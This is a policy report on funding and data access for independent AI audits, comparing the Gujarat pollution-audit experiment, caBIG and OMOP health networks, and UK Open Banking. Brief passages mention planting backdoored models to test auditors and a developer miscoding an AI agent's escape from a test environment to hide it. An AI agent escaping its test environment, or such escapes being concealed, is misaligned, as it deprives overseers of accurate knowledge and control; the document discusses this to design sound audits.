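Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but an accredited auditor still has a reason to please the company that hires it. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which took the choice of auditor away from the factories being audited.

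### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report in a fixed format to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

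The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The equivalent limit under the EU's Digital Services Act is ten years.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Yet the factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some audit reports were said to cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

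### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
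- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual emissions.

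### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In the repeat measurements, 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

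The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Better auditors do not seem to explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the economists belong, reports this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. In the original paper, however, the fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of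 readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut the factory's power in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases for factories less than 50 percent over the limit.

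### Four changes in one package

Nobody knows how much each of the four parts contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few factories to test them separately. The bonuses may have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped relative to the old system when the bonuses began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison.

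Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Checks alone would do little if factories could still choose auditors known for leniency, and a randomly assigned auditor might still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

The regulator adopted a version of the package across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and according to J-PAL the factories pay a fixed cost for the audit. The factories therefore fund the audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or the fee. The experiment did not test this exact arrangement.

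3ie, which supported the study, attributes the reform partly to broad agreement among the regulator, factories and auditors that the old system was failing. But industry had gone to court to have the audit requirement thrown out, so the factories' agreement did not mean they wanted stricter audits.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's results suggest that rotation, certification and the threat of decertification are unreliable safeguards while companies still choose and pay their auditors. The remedy is harder to apply to AI, mainly because it relied on repeat measurements. A second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and see whether the first had lied. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way if the developer keeps the same model version available and both teams use the same settings. Even then, a mismatch wouldn't necessarily show dishonesty, as the national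 institutes' differing maths scores showed.

Many of an AI auditor's conclusions are judgements rather than measurements. If an auditor judges that a developer's safeguards make a catastrophe very unlikely, a year without one is almost no evidence of whether the judgement was right, so a regulator would have no accurate figure on which to base a bonus. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

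Repeating an AI audit would also be expensive. If a thorough audit costs $1 million and a repeat costs the same, a 20 percent chance of a repeat adds an average of $200,000 per audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including new pollution-control equipment.

A cheaper check would be to plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor notices. For AI, a regulator could give auditors a model with a hidden backdoor or a set of company records with a missing incident report. This would test whether auditors look carefully and report what they find, but not whether they'd be equally frank about a paying client.

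There are also far fewer AI auditors and developers than there were audit firms and plants in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough for random assignment to work. If there were only three qualified AI auditors and one had recently advised the developer, the random choice would be between the other two. AI auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly, which would suit AI better than a new auditor every year.

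The Gujarat reform gave auditors a reason to report honestly, and those auditors could take the samples they needed. But an AI auditor with poor access may report honestly and still be wrong.

### Five ways to pay for an AI audit

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays directly | Developer | A critical report may cost the auditor its client |
| Philanthropy | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Donations are limited, and the developer can refuse to take part |
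| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Companies may stop contributing |
| Public money | Government | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |
| Developer pays a fixed fee to an assigned auditor | Regulator | Requires legal authority and enough qualified auditors |

Direct payment is about to become more common. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges, which build on a White House accord from September, are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore agree to a narrow scope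 and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system, and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited firms, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that payment should not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for future work. They also want audit firms not to rely on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other fields often set the threshold at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. An auditor that served only the six companies in the accord and charged them equally would get about 17 percent of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also do other work.

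Philanthropic funding lets an auditor operate without fees from developers. One example is AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini with secret prompts. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists donors including Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, and says that none provides a majority of the funding. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts API credits, which pay for use of a company's models, but no cash from frontier developers.

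These rules reduce AVERI's conflicts of interest without removing them. Some donors are current or former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies and may own shares in them. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards, and auditors could be paid to check compliance with them. Credits can also be valuable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that an investigation by the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of tokens on credits that OpenAI paid for. An evaluator that depends on such credits could be harmed by losing them, even if it never accepts cash.

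AVERI's budget also shows that philanthropy could fund little auditing. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. At $1 million each, 13 thorough audits would use up the full $13 million and leave nothing for research. AVERI is a think tank that runs pilots and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, so its donors are paying mainly to develop methods and standards.

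### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. Six such companies would raise $60 million to $300 million, enough for at least 60 audits at $1 million each.

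An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods and rotate them after a set period with the same company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

The proposal resembles the Gujarat experiment in two ways, outside selection and pooled payment. It lacks the random repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses, although it recommends that a second person check the work. The fund would also depend on the companies being assessed. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money. An assessor could safely upset one company but might hesitate to publish something that made several stop contributing. A compulsory levy would be a more secure source of funding.

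Governments can also pay for testing directly. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million, several times what AVERI hoped to raise to fund two years.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect industry fees and assign auditors to audits. This is the American proposal closest to Gujarat's current system, except that the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will expose federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is one reason it recommends that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

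Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers and business customers, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. The six companies have instead pledged to hire their own auditors by that date.

### Accepting thin access to keep a client

An auditor that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings to protect their access to future models. Pooled funding would not solve this problem if developers could still decide which auditors get access.

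A paid auditor faces more pressure to accept limited access. Suppose a developer's business is worth $1 million to an auditor over several years, but the developer offers only black-box access and a few selected documents. If the auditor accepts, there is a 5 percent chance that it will miss a serious problem and later lose $4 million in business as a result. The expected value of accepting is therefore $1 million − (0.05 × $4 million) = $800,000.

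If the auditor insists on better access, the developer will hire someone else with probability q. Assuming better access would reveal the problem, insisting is worth (1 − q) × $1 million to the auditor, which exceeds $800,000 only if q is below 20 percent. If less demanding competitors raise q to 50 percent, insisting is worth $500,000, and a rational auditor accepts the thin access. The calculation leaves out the harm to the public from a missed problem, since the auditor wouldn't bear most of it.

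A common minimum level of access could change the auditor's decision without changing who pays. If every accredited auditor had to refuse work below that level, the developer would gain little by switching auditors. If q fell to 10 percent, insisting on access would be worth $900,000 to the auditor, more than giving in. The auditor could also cite the rule when asking for access, which is easier than telling clients that it doesn't trust their documents.

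This works only if auditors risk losing their accreditation when they accept less than the minimum. Otherwise the least demanding firm would win the business. The developer must also need an audit, because under a voluntary scheme it could respond to a strict minimum by hiring nobody, and q might stay high. Illinois's law makes audits compulsory but sets no such minimum, so developers can still look for an auditor who asks for less. A legal duty combined with a common minimum would prevent developers from doing either.

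Developers might then treat the minimum as the most they had to provide. Auditors would need the right to ask for more when they found something worrying, and to list any refused requests in the published report.

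## Federated health data: caBIG, which closed, and OMOP, which spread

Even with a minimum level of access, auditors would receive records that every company formats differently. Health researchers have the same problem with hospitals, which record one disease under many different codes and often cannot share patient data outside the hospital. One solution is a federated data network, in which holders keep their data and researchers send them questions or programs.

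The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) spent at least $350 million between 2004 and 2010 on a federated health data network called the cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid, or caBIG, then replaced it in 2012. Another network formed around OMOP, a common data model. Each data holder converts its data to OMOP's agreed structure and vocabulary, so that the same query runs on every holder's data. By December 2025, 544 data sources used OMOP.

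### caBIG's aims and compatibility rules

NCI wanted cancer researchers, doctors and patients to be able to share data and knowledge. Its staff visited 49 of its 61 designated cancer centres and asked what they needed. By far the most common answers were tools for managing clinical data and people to run them.

NCI also planned to connect the centres through a network called caGrid, develop a common language for cancer data, and build or adapt software for many kinds of cancer research. Each institution would keep control of its own data, and the software would be free and open source. NCI expected the project to become self-sustaining.

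*The CAP cancer protocols* describes caBIG's four layers of compatibility: interfaces, information models, metadata and controlled vocabularies. If one hospital sends another the entry "grade: 3", the interface delivers it. The information model shows that the grade describes a tumour, not a patient, the metadata identify the grading scale, and the vocabulary defines "3".

Software could reach one of four levels in each layer. According to *Development of the Lymphoma Enterprise Architecture Database*, "legacy" software could not exchange data with outside systems. "Bronze" software had a documented interface through which other programs could request data. "Silver" software also had to organise the data behind that interface into well-defined objects, and "gold" was stricter. A system needed silver in all four layers to connect to caGrid.

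The National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011), a review by eight outside experts, found that commercial software could not be certified above bronze, the lowest useful level, because caBIG had no defined process for doing so. Yet caBIG labelled its own tissue-tracking software silver without a formal test. Outside testing was feasible, since an outside university had formally tested *cPath*, a biology database that caBIG supported. When the review reached NCI's advisory board, the *Board of Scientific Advisors Minutes of Meeting* (2011) recorded a concern that an organisation would have a conflict of interest if it both set the standards and used them to promote its own software.

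### What $350 million bought

NCI's new director had begun reviewing the institute's largest programmes in 2010. Over four months, the expert reviewers interviewed 59 people at 46 institutions and examined caBIG's own spending and usage figures. According to Goldberg (2011), caBIG officials had recently told The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, that the programme had cost $200 million over six years. The reviewers put the total at $350 million or more, including at least $60 million for contractors to manage the work.

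By then caBIG offered more than 70 software tools. The most expensive were seldom the most popular:

| Tool | Purpose | Cost to caBIG | Use found by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials suite | Run trials and collect their data | At least $50 million | In production at 8 of 51 cancer centres |
| caArray | Store data on gene activity | $9.3 million | About a dozen serious users |
| caGrid | Connect institutions' data | At least $8.9 million | Infrastructure tools in production at 7 of 51 centres |
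| caTissue | Track tissue samples | About $5 million | Adopted by many centres |
| GenePattern | Analyse genetic data | $1.8 million | The most praised of 32 laboratory research tools |

Some of these figures are uncertain. A second caBIG table listed 15 cancer centres using the programme's tools for collecting trial data, and the board's minutes record the cost of the trials suite as about $100 million. The reviewers found the budget information inconsistent and "extremely difficult to decipher", and recommended a full financial audit.

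The trials suite had to compete with systems that hospitals already used. Between 60 and 70 percent of the cancer centres ran OnCore or Velos, both commercial products. Replacing either one meant retraining nurses and data managers and rebuilding the connections to laboratory and medical records. Free software saved the centres the licence fee, but that was small compared with the cost of this work.

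caGrid was hard to run even for a centre that wanted it. It needed resident experts in the Java programming language, had no graphical screens for basic administration, and kept changing. The University of Chicago had helped to develop caGrid but reported that it did not use it. Several interviewees also doubted that there was much to gain, because few institutions had put data on the network. One reported that caGrid was in place but unused, adding: "Cancer center doesn't really want to share data anyways".

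The National Cancer Institute's reviewers traced many of these problems to caBIG's decision to build the technology first and look for uses later. Contractors who knew software but not cancer research made key decisions, and no independent scientists oversaw them. The programme also had not dealt with legal and cultural barriers, such as hospital ethics boards' restrictions on sharing patient data.

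NCI funded staff at the cancer centres to promote caBIG, and some of them spent part of their time on the centres' general computing work. The reviewers suspected that this money discouraged the centres from reporting that the tools did not work. Without it, NCI might have heard about these problems sooner.

Interviews can give a skewed picture, and the reviewers interviewed the makers of Velos and OnCore, which competed with caBIG. But the reviewers also report that strong supporters and critics made many of the same points. The low figures for production use came from caBIG itself.

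### The defence of caBIG, and what survived

Kenneth Buetow, the programme's director, had defended caBIG in an email to The Cancer Letter before the board met. Goldberg quotes him as saying that 56 of NCI's 65 cancer centres used it, no two in quite the same way, because its parts were modular. On this view, it was unfair to ask which centres used every part.

That is a reasonable defence of the software but a weaker one of the network, because Buetow's count includes a centre that used a single tool to track its own tissue samples. The reviewers found that most investigators who had adopted caBIG tools shared data only within a laboratory or small research group.

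Only one US cancer centre, at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, used the whole trials suite. It had been an ideal customer in 2006, with no research data system to replace and no budget for a commercial one. The tools eventually worked well, but each took up to a year of work, and the centre needed 15 staff to run them. Cheryl Lane, who managed the work, thought NCI's plan was logical but said the software it released "was not really ready".

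Daniel Masys, who chaired the oversight committee set up after the review, said in The ASCO Post's *Lessons Learned From caBIG* that "caBIG really works", especially in developing standards for data exchange. The reviewers agreed about the standards. Most of the trial software used at cancer centres, including commercial products that competed with caBIG's own, had incorporated its vocabularies.

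The advisory board accepted the review unanimously in March 2011. By June, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had agreed to keep the standards, phase out software development outside the programme's core, and hand many tools to outside open-source groups. NCI's *caBIG® Program Update* (2011) shows that the institute cut the programme's regular budget for that year from $45 million to $33 million, and its economic stimulus money from $103 million to $43 million.

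Buetow resigned that December. Proffitt (2012), in *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy*, reported that work on data standards, medical imaging and tissue banking had continued. According to a project description on Grantome, NCI started a successor, the National Cancer Informatics Program, in May 2012. The successor's public code collection shows updates to caTissue and to a browser for NCI's medical vocabulary as late as August 2017 (National Cancer Informatics Program). The caBIG grid and brand closed, but some of the program's work continued.

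### One study program, many hospitals

OMOP is named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a five-year project by industry, government and academia that ended in 2013. Its researchers wanted to know which statistical methods could find true associations in health records without raising false alarms. They needed tools for converting data to a common data model so they could compare methods across very different databases. A volunteer community called Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) took over the model and still maintains it.

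A typical study has four steps:

1. Each hospital copies its records into OMOP's standard tables, which include patients, visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements. It translates its local codes into OMOP's vocabulary. It does this once, then updates the copy as new records arrive.
2. The researchers who lead the study write a protocol and a program that carries out the analysis.
3. Each participating hospital runs the program on its own computers, behind its own firewall.
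4. The hospitals send back summary statistics, which the lead researchers combine.

A hypothetical study counts how many people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have a stroke within a year. Hospital A has old records in one American coding system, and Hospital B uses the system that replaced it. The patient numbers are invented.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding system | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM |
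| Local code | 427.31 | I48.91 |
| Local description | Atrial fibrillation | Unspecified atrial fibrillation |
| OMOP concept | 313217, atrial fibrillation | 313217, atrial fibrillation |
| Patients found | 400 | 900 |
| Strokes within a year | 12 | 18 |

A program that searched for I48.91 would find nobody at Hospital A, but one that searches for concept 313217 finds patients at both hospitals. The researchers can then calculate a combined rate of 30 strokes among 1,300 patients, or 2.3 percent, without seeing anyone's record.

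The researchers cannot tell from these totals why Hospital A's rate is 3 percent and Hospital B's is 2 percent. Hospital A's patients may be older. If the program didn't count patients by age, the researchers must send another program and ask both hospitals to run it. PySyft's enclave-based queries have the same drawback, since the person asking the question has to anticipate which details they will need to explain the answer.

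Real studies follow this pattern with more databases. *Psychiatric and neuropsychiatric sequelae of COVID-19 within 2 years* used five, from France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. Each database holder could run the same code locally and share only aggregated results.

### Who has converted, and why

Ryan (2025), in *OHDSI 2025 Year in Review*, counts 544 data sources in 54 countries, with 974 million unique patient records, equal to about 12 percent of the world's population. The number of people may be lower, because someone who has used two hospitals could appear in both hospitals' databases, and records that stay behind separate firewalls are hard to match.

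*Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* describes a European network that had 210 data sources in 30 countries in September 2024. The average source covered 2.1 million people, but half covered fewer than about 458,000, so a few large databases held much of the data.

A hospital can benefit from converting its data even if it never joins an international study. *Kineret*, a paper on the conversion of Israel's largest hospital network, reports that researchers often waited long for overworked specialists to extract records, and sometimes abandoned their studies. Converted data also work with OHDSI's free software, which includes 41 packages for the statistical language R. As more hospitals convert, the software attracts more contributors and each new member can join more studies.

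Academic credit is another attraction. Ryan reports more than 900 publications from OHDSI's collaborations, over 150 of them in 2025. Funders can also add pressure. Emory OMOP's *OMOP Enterprise v1.0.0 Released* mentions a US National Institutes of Health funding call, with a deadline in March 2026, that required OMOP for combining health records across a network of research sites.

Regulators provide steadier work. The European Medicines Agency runs DARWIN EU, a network that in 2026 has about 40 data partners in 18 European countries and access to data on more than 250 million patients. The network has delivered about 110 studies. One of them, *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines*, used six databases in six countries to track prescriptions of valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a fetus, to women of childbearing age. All six data holders had already converted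 their data, so the researchers could use the same tools on every database.

On the three-grade scale of adoption, DARWIN EU has made OMOP routine. Adoption elsewhere is harder to judge, because the figure of 544 counts sources that have converted their data, not how often anyone uses them. caBIG also had impressive totals, including more than 145 connection points on caGrid, shortly before the review found little data passing between them. In the UK, the European network helped 22 organisations convert their data, but *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* reports that use of the converted data has been "more limited". The paper presents a new network of seven British data partners covering 57 million people, which may increase that use.

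*Attitudes Toward Common Data Models Among Chinese Biomedical Professionals* surveyed 418 people and found that 78 percent were not familiar with any common data model.

### The cost of converting, and what gets lost

Hospitals converting their records to OMOP need people who understand both those records and OMOP's vocabulary. The work continues after the first conversion because the vocabulary keeps changing. According to Emory OMOP, a February 2026 release updated 11 of the component vocabularies.

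Whether conversion saves staff time overall depends on how often researchers use the data. Suppose conversion takes 200 staff-days and upkeep takes 20 days a year, while each study saves 15 days of preparing data. With four studies a year, the hospital saves 60 days, or 40 after upkeep, and makes up the initial 200 days in five years. With only one study a year, upkeep takes five more days than the hospital saves, so the hospital would lose time each year even if a grant covered the initial conversion.

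Converting data can also lose detail. *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources and Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Integration* notes that OMOP's tables capture the most common and central elements of health data "without claiming to be exhaustive". Newer kinds of information may have no obvious place. In 2026, for example, OHDSI's members were still discussing how to store machine-learning predictions alongside patients' records.

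Diagnoses can also become vaguer. Suppose Hospital B has its own code for atrial fibrillation first detected by a patient's smartwatch. If OMOP's vocabulary has no matching concept, the hospital has to use the general concept for atrial fibrillation. It can keep its original code in a separate column, but a shared program that searches by concept will not distinguish these cases from other atrial fibrillation.

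Conversion to the standard cannot add detail that the original codes lack. Hospital A's old code covers every type of atrial fibrillation, whereas Hospital B's system has separate codes for cases that come and go and cases that persist. A study that needs this distinction has to leave out Hospital A's patients, however well both hospitals have followed the standard.

A common model does not give researchers a standing right to the data either. *Temporal trends in epidemiology and patient characteristics of 36 cancers*, the plan for a 2026 study, describes how its organisers recruited databases through direct requests and announcements at OHDSI meetings. By June they had 20 databases in 16 countries, and each holder had decided separately to take part.

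### Sentinel: a regulator that pays for answers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar network called Sentinel, which looks for harmful side effects of drugs already on the market. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* traces Sentinel's data model to 2008 and says researchers have since used it for hundreds of privacy-preserving analyses. The FDA manages and funds the system, according to the funding statement in *Adverse outcomes among pregnant women with COVID‐19 according to hospitalization status*.

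Sentinel's data come largely from health insurers, which convert their claims records to a common data model and keep them behind their own firewalls. In *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, the plan for a trial on prescriptions for people with Alzheimer's disease, a coordinating centre at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute wrote one program to find eligible patients, and the insurers Humana and Anthem each ran it. The common model made this search easier, but the final analysis still needed a separate agreement, under which the insurers were to send de-identified records of individual patients to a university.

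Most of Sentinel's work starts with a question the FDA needs to answer. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* studied the risks of blood thinners for people with atrial fibrillation, using data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme. The study counted as public health surveillance under the FDA's authority, so the researchers did not need approval from an ethics board, whereas caBIG had largely left its users to deal with ethics approval themselves.

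NCI was also a public funder and spent generously, but mostly on software and on staff to promote it. The FDA pays for a system that answers its questions about drugs, so if nobody can use the data, the agency finds out as soon as it requests a study. NCI could fund caGrid for years without learning that hardly anyone used it.

Sentinel's success has not led everyone to one shared standard. Sentinel uses its own data model, and so does PCORnet, a research network whose model grew out of Sentinel's. A hospital or insurer that wants to serve both Sentinel and an OMOP network may have to convert its data twice.

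### Which differences mattered

Whether a tool had to replace existing software probably mattered a great deal. OMOP works on a copy of a hospital's data, so doctors and nurses can keep using their current systems. Adopting caBIG's trials suite meant changing software centres relied on every day.

caBIG's own tools provide better evidence for this than the comparison with OMOP does, because the same institute promoted all of them to the same centres over the same period. caTissue spread where centres had no long-standing system for tracking samples and could find few commercial alternatives. The trials suite cost far more and failed where centres already had both. NCI's subsidies can't explain the contrast, since they supported caBIG's tools in general. The quality of the software might, because users complained of more bugs in parts of the trials suite.

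A defined use also seems to have helped. OMOP's founders began with a specific problem, detecting the effects of drugs in health records, and regulators still need that work done. GenePattern was already well established at a research institute before caBIG paid to extend it. caGrid did not start with a defined use, and the reviewers struggled to find cancer projects that needed it rather than cheaper or existing technology.

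caBIG also had a large budget, relied on contractors and tried to serve all of cancer research, while OMOP began with a narrower purpose and grew through a volunteer community. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome, and two cases are too few to tell which did. The contrast between a government programme and a volunteer community is also only partial, because government agencies have supported OMOP heavily and industry has a strong interest in it. Ryan, for example, is a vice president at Johnson & Johnson, which sells drugs.

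OMOP may also have had better timing. When the Arkansas centre first looked at caBIG in 2006, its researchers kept patients' information in spreadsheets on their own laptops. Hospitals that adopted OMOP a decade later had far more electronic data to convert. OHDSI's founders could also have learned from caBIG's mistakes, although none of this evidence shows that they did.

### Hospitals study patients, but auditors study the developer

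AI developers could use OMOP's basic method by converting their incident logs into a common format. An auditor could then send each company the same program to count, say, how often staff had switched off a safety filter. As with OMOP, companies would not have to change their working systems, and auditors would get comparable figures without needing a copy of every log.

But hospitals in an OMOP study pool data about their patients, usually to learn about a disease or a drug. If the study finds that a blood thinner causes too many strokes, the drug's maker may suffer but the hospitals do not. An audited developer, by contrast, supplies evidence about its own conduct and could lose customers or be sued if the result is bad. Hospitals might be much less willing to take part if every study ranked them by how many patients died from surgical errors.

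That difference affects how far researchers can trust the holder of the data. In an OMOP network, each hospital translates its own records, runs the program and sends back the result. This works partly because a hospital has little reason to falsify its count of strokes. An AI developer might have a reason to record an agent's escape from a test environment under the same code as a routine network fault. The program would then run without error and report no escapes. An auditor would need to compare a sample of the converted entries with the original logs and confirm that the company had run the agreed program on every converted entry.

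Refusals also matter more in an audit. If one of the 20 databases in the cancer study had been withdrawn, the researchers could have continued with 19 and lost a little precision. An auditor examining one developer has no other source for that developer's records. OMOP could therefore spread among willing hospitals while others stayed out, but an audit standard that reached only willing developers would miss those with the most to hide.

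## Open Banking and Gaia-X: access to company data with and without a mandate

A regulator can order unwilling companies to adopt a standard. In 2017, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to give outside firms access to customers' data through a common interface. American banks and technology companies built a similar standard while opponents fought the federal rule that would have made access compulsory. Participation in Gaia-X, a European cloud and data federation that Germany announced in 2019, has been voluntary from the start.

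### What the nine banks had to do

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found that large, established banks faced too little competition. One reason was that customers could not easily share their account history with other firms, which needed it to make them a better offer. The CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* (2023) describes the remedy, known as Open Banking. Nine banks had to create and pay for an Open Banking Implementation Entity, which would agree common standards and make them available for free.

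The order required two standards by 13 January 2018, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking*. The "read-only" standard covers information that isn't about any particular customer, such as the accounts a bank offers. The "read/write" standard lets an outside firm see a customer's transactions and start payments from the account. The banks are not allowed to charge for either.

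A trustee chaired the new body, proposed its timetable, monitored the banks' progress and advised the CMA. If a bank fell behind, the CMA could issue formal directions.

The order set out how the nine banks should provide access, and a separate law determined who could have it. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, any regulated firm has a legal right to access a customer's online payment account if the customer explicitly consents. The Financial Conduct Authority vets these firms, and a bank can't require a contract with each one. Firms have this right with every account provider, not only the nine, and many smaller banks chose to use the same standard.

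The order and the regulations together covered all four layers of an access standard: the interface, the data format, the legal terms and the vetting. An outside firm could therefore get authorised once and connect to all nine banks. AI auditors have no comparable authorisation, since accreditation for them is still at an early stage.

### From consent to delivery

The banks deliver the data through APIs. Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to show her spending:

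1. The app tells her which data it wants, such as her balance and a year of transactions, and she agrees.
2. The app sends the bank a request listing those data. It identifies itself with a digital certificate, which the bank checks.
3. The app passes her to the bank's own website or app. She logs in there and chooses which accounts to share, so the budgeting app never sees her password.
4. The bank gives the app an access token, a temporary digital key that works only for the data she agreed to share.
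5. The app presents the token each time it asks for data. The bank checks it and returns the transactions in the standard format.

The customer can withdraw her consent at any time, and the app has to ask her to renew it every 90 days. If she also has an account at another of the nine banks, the app can reuse nearly all of its code.

Open Banking can handle requests automatically, without an official approving each one, because a regulator has already vetted the firm, the customer has consented, and the standard defines what the bank must return. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a regulator decides on each research project.

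Software can also test compliance with a precise standard. The implementation body publishes a tool that sends sample requests to a bank's interface and compares the replies with the specification. If a required field is missing, the tool reports which one. Nobody could write such a test for the "sufficient" access that AEF-1 requires.

The body, Open Banking Limited, also monitors the interfaces' availability and response times. For June 2026 it reported an average response time of 349 milliseconds and availability of 99.80 percent, weighted toward busier banks. The simple average availability across banks was 99.35 percent. In a 30-day month, those availability figures correspond to about 1.4 and 4.7 hours of downtime. The less busy interfaces were apparently less reliable.

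### Late banks and rising use

Several of the nine banks needed extra time to meet the January 2018 deadline, and some early interfaces were awkward to use. A customer who started in a phone app might have to switch to a web page and type in her online banking details, even if she normally opened her bank's app with a fingerprint. The trustee set a deadline for fixing this, and five banks missed it. The Open Banking Implementation Entity's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019) announced that the CMA had intervened, particularly over mobile app functions.

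The CMA approved changes to the timetable in November 2017 and July 2018 and published a final version in May 2020. It declared the programme "substantially complete" in January 2023, five years after launch. By then six banks had finished the last major item, a way for customers to move varying sums between their own accounts automatically. Allied Irish Bank, Bank of Ireland and Danske Bank had not, but the CMA's test for substantial completion required only a majority of the nine. Five months later the CMA was still writing to Bank of Ireland about the delay, according to its *Retail banking market investigation* page.

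Some banks were late, but the deadlines made it obvious which ones, and the CMA had the power to pursue them.

Use of open banking grew slowly at first, passing one million customers in January 2020. The later figures below come from the CMA (2022), Finextra's *UK open banking hits 15 million users* (July 2024 and July 2025) and Open Banking Limited (other dates).

| Date | Reported users or connections |
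|---|---|
| June 2022 | More than 6 million |
| July 2024 | 10 million |
| March 2025 | 13.3 million |
| July 2025 | More than 15 million |
| November 2025 | 16.56 million |
| June 2026 | 18.81 million |

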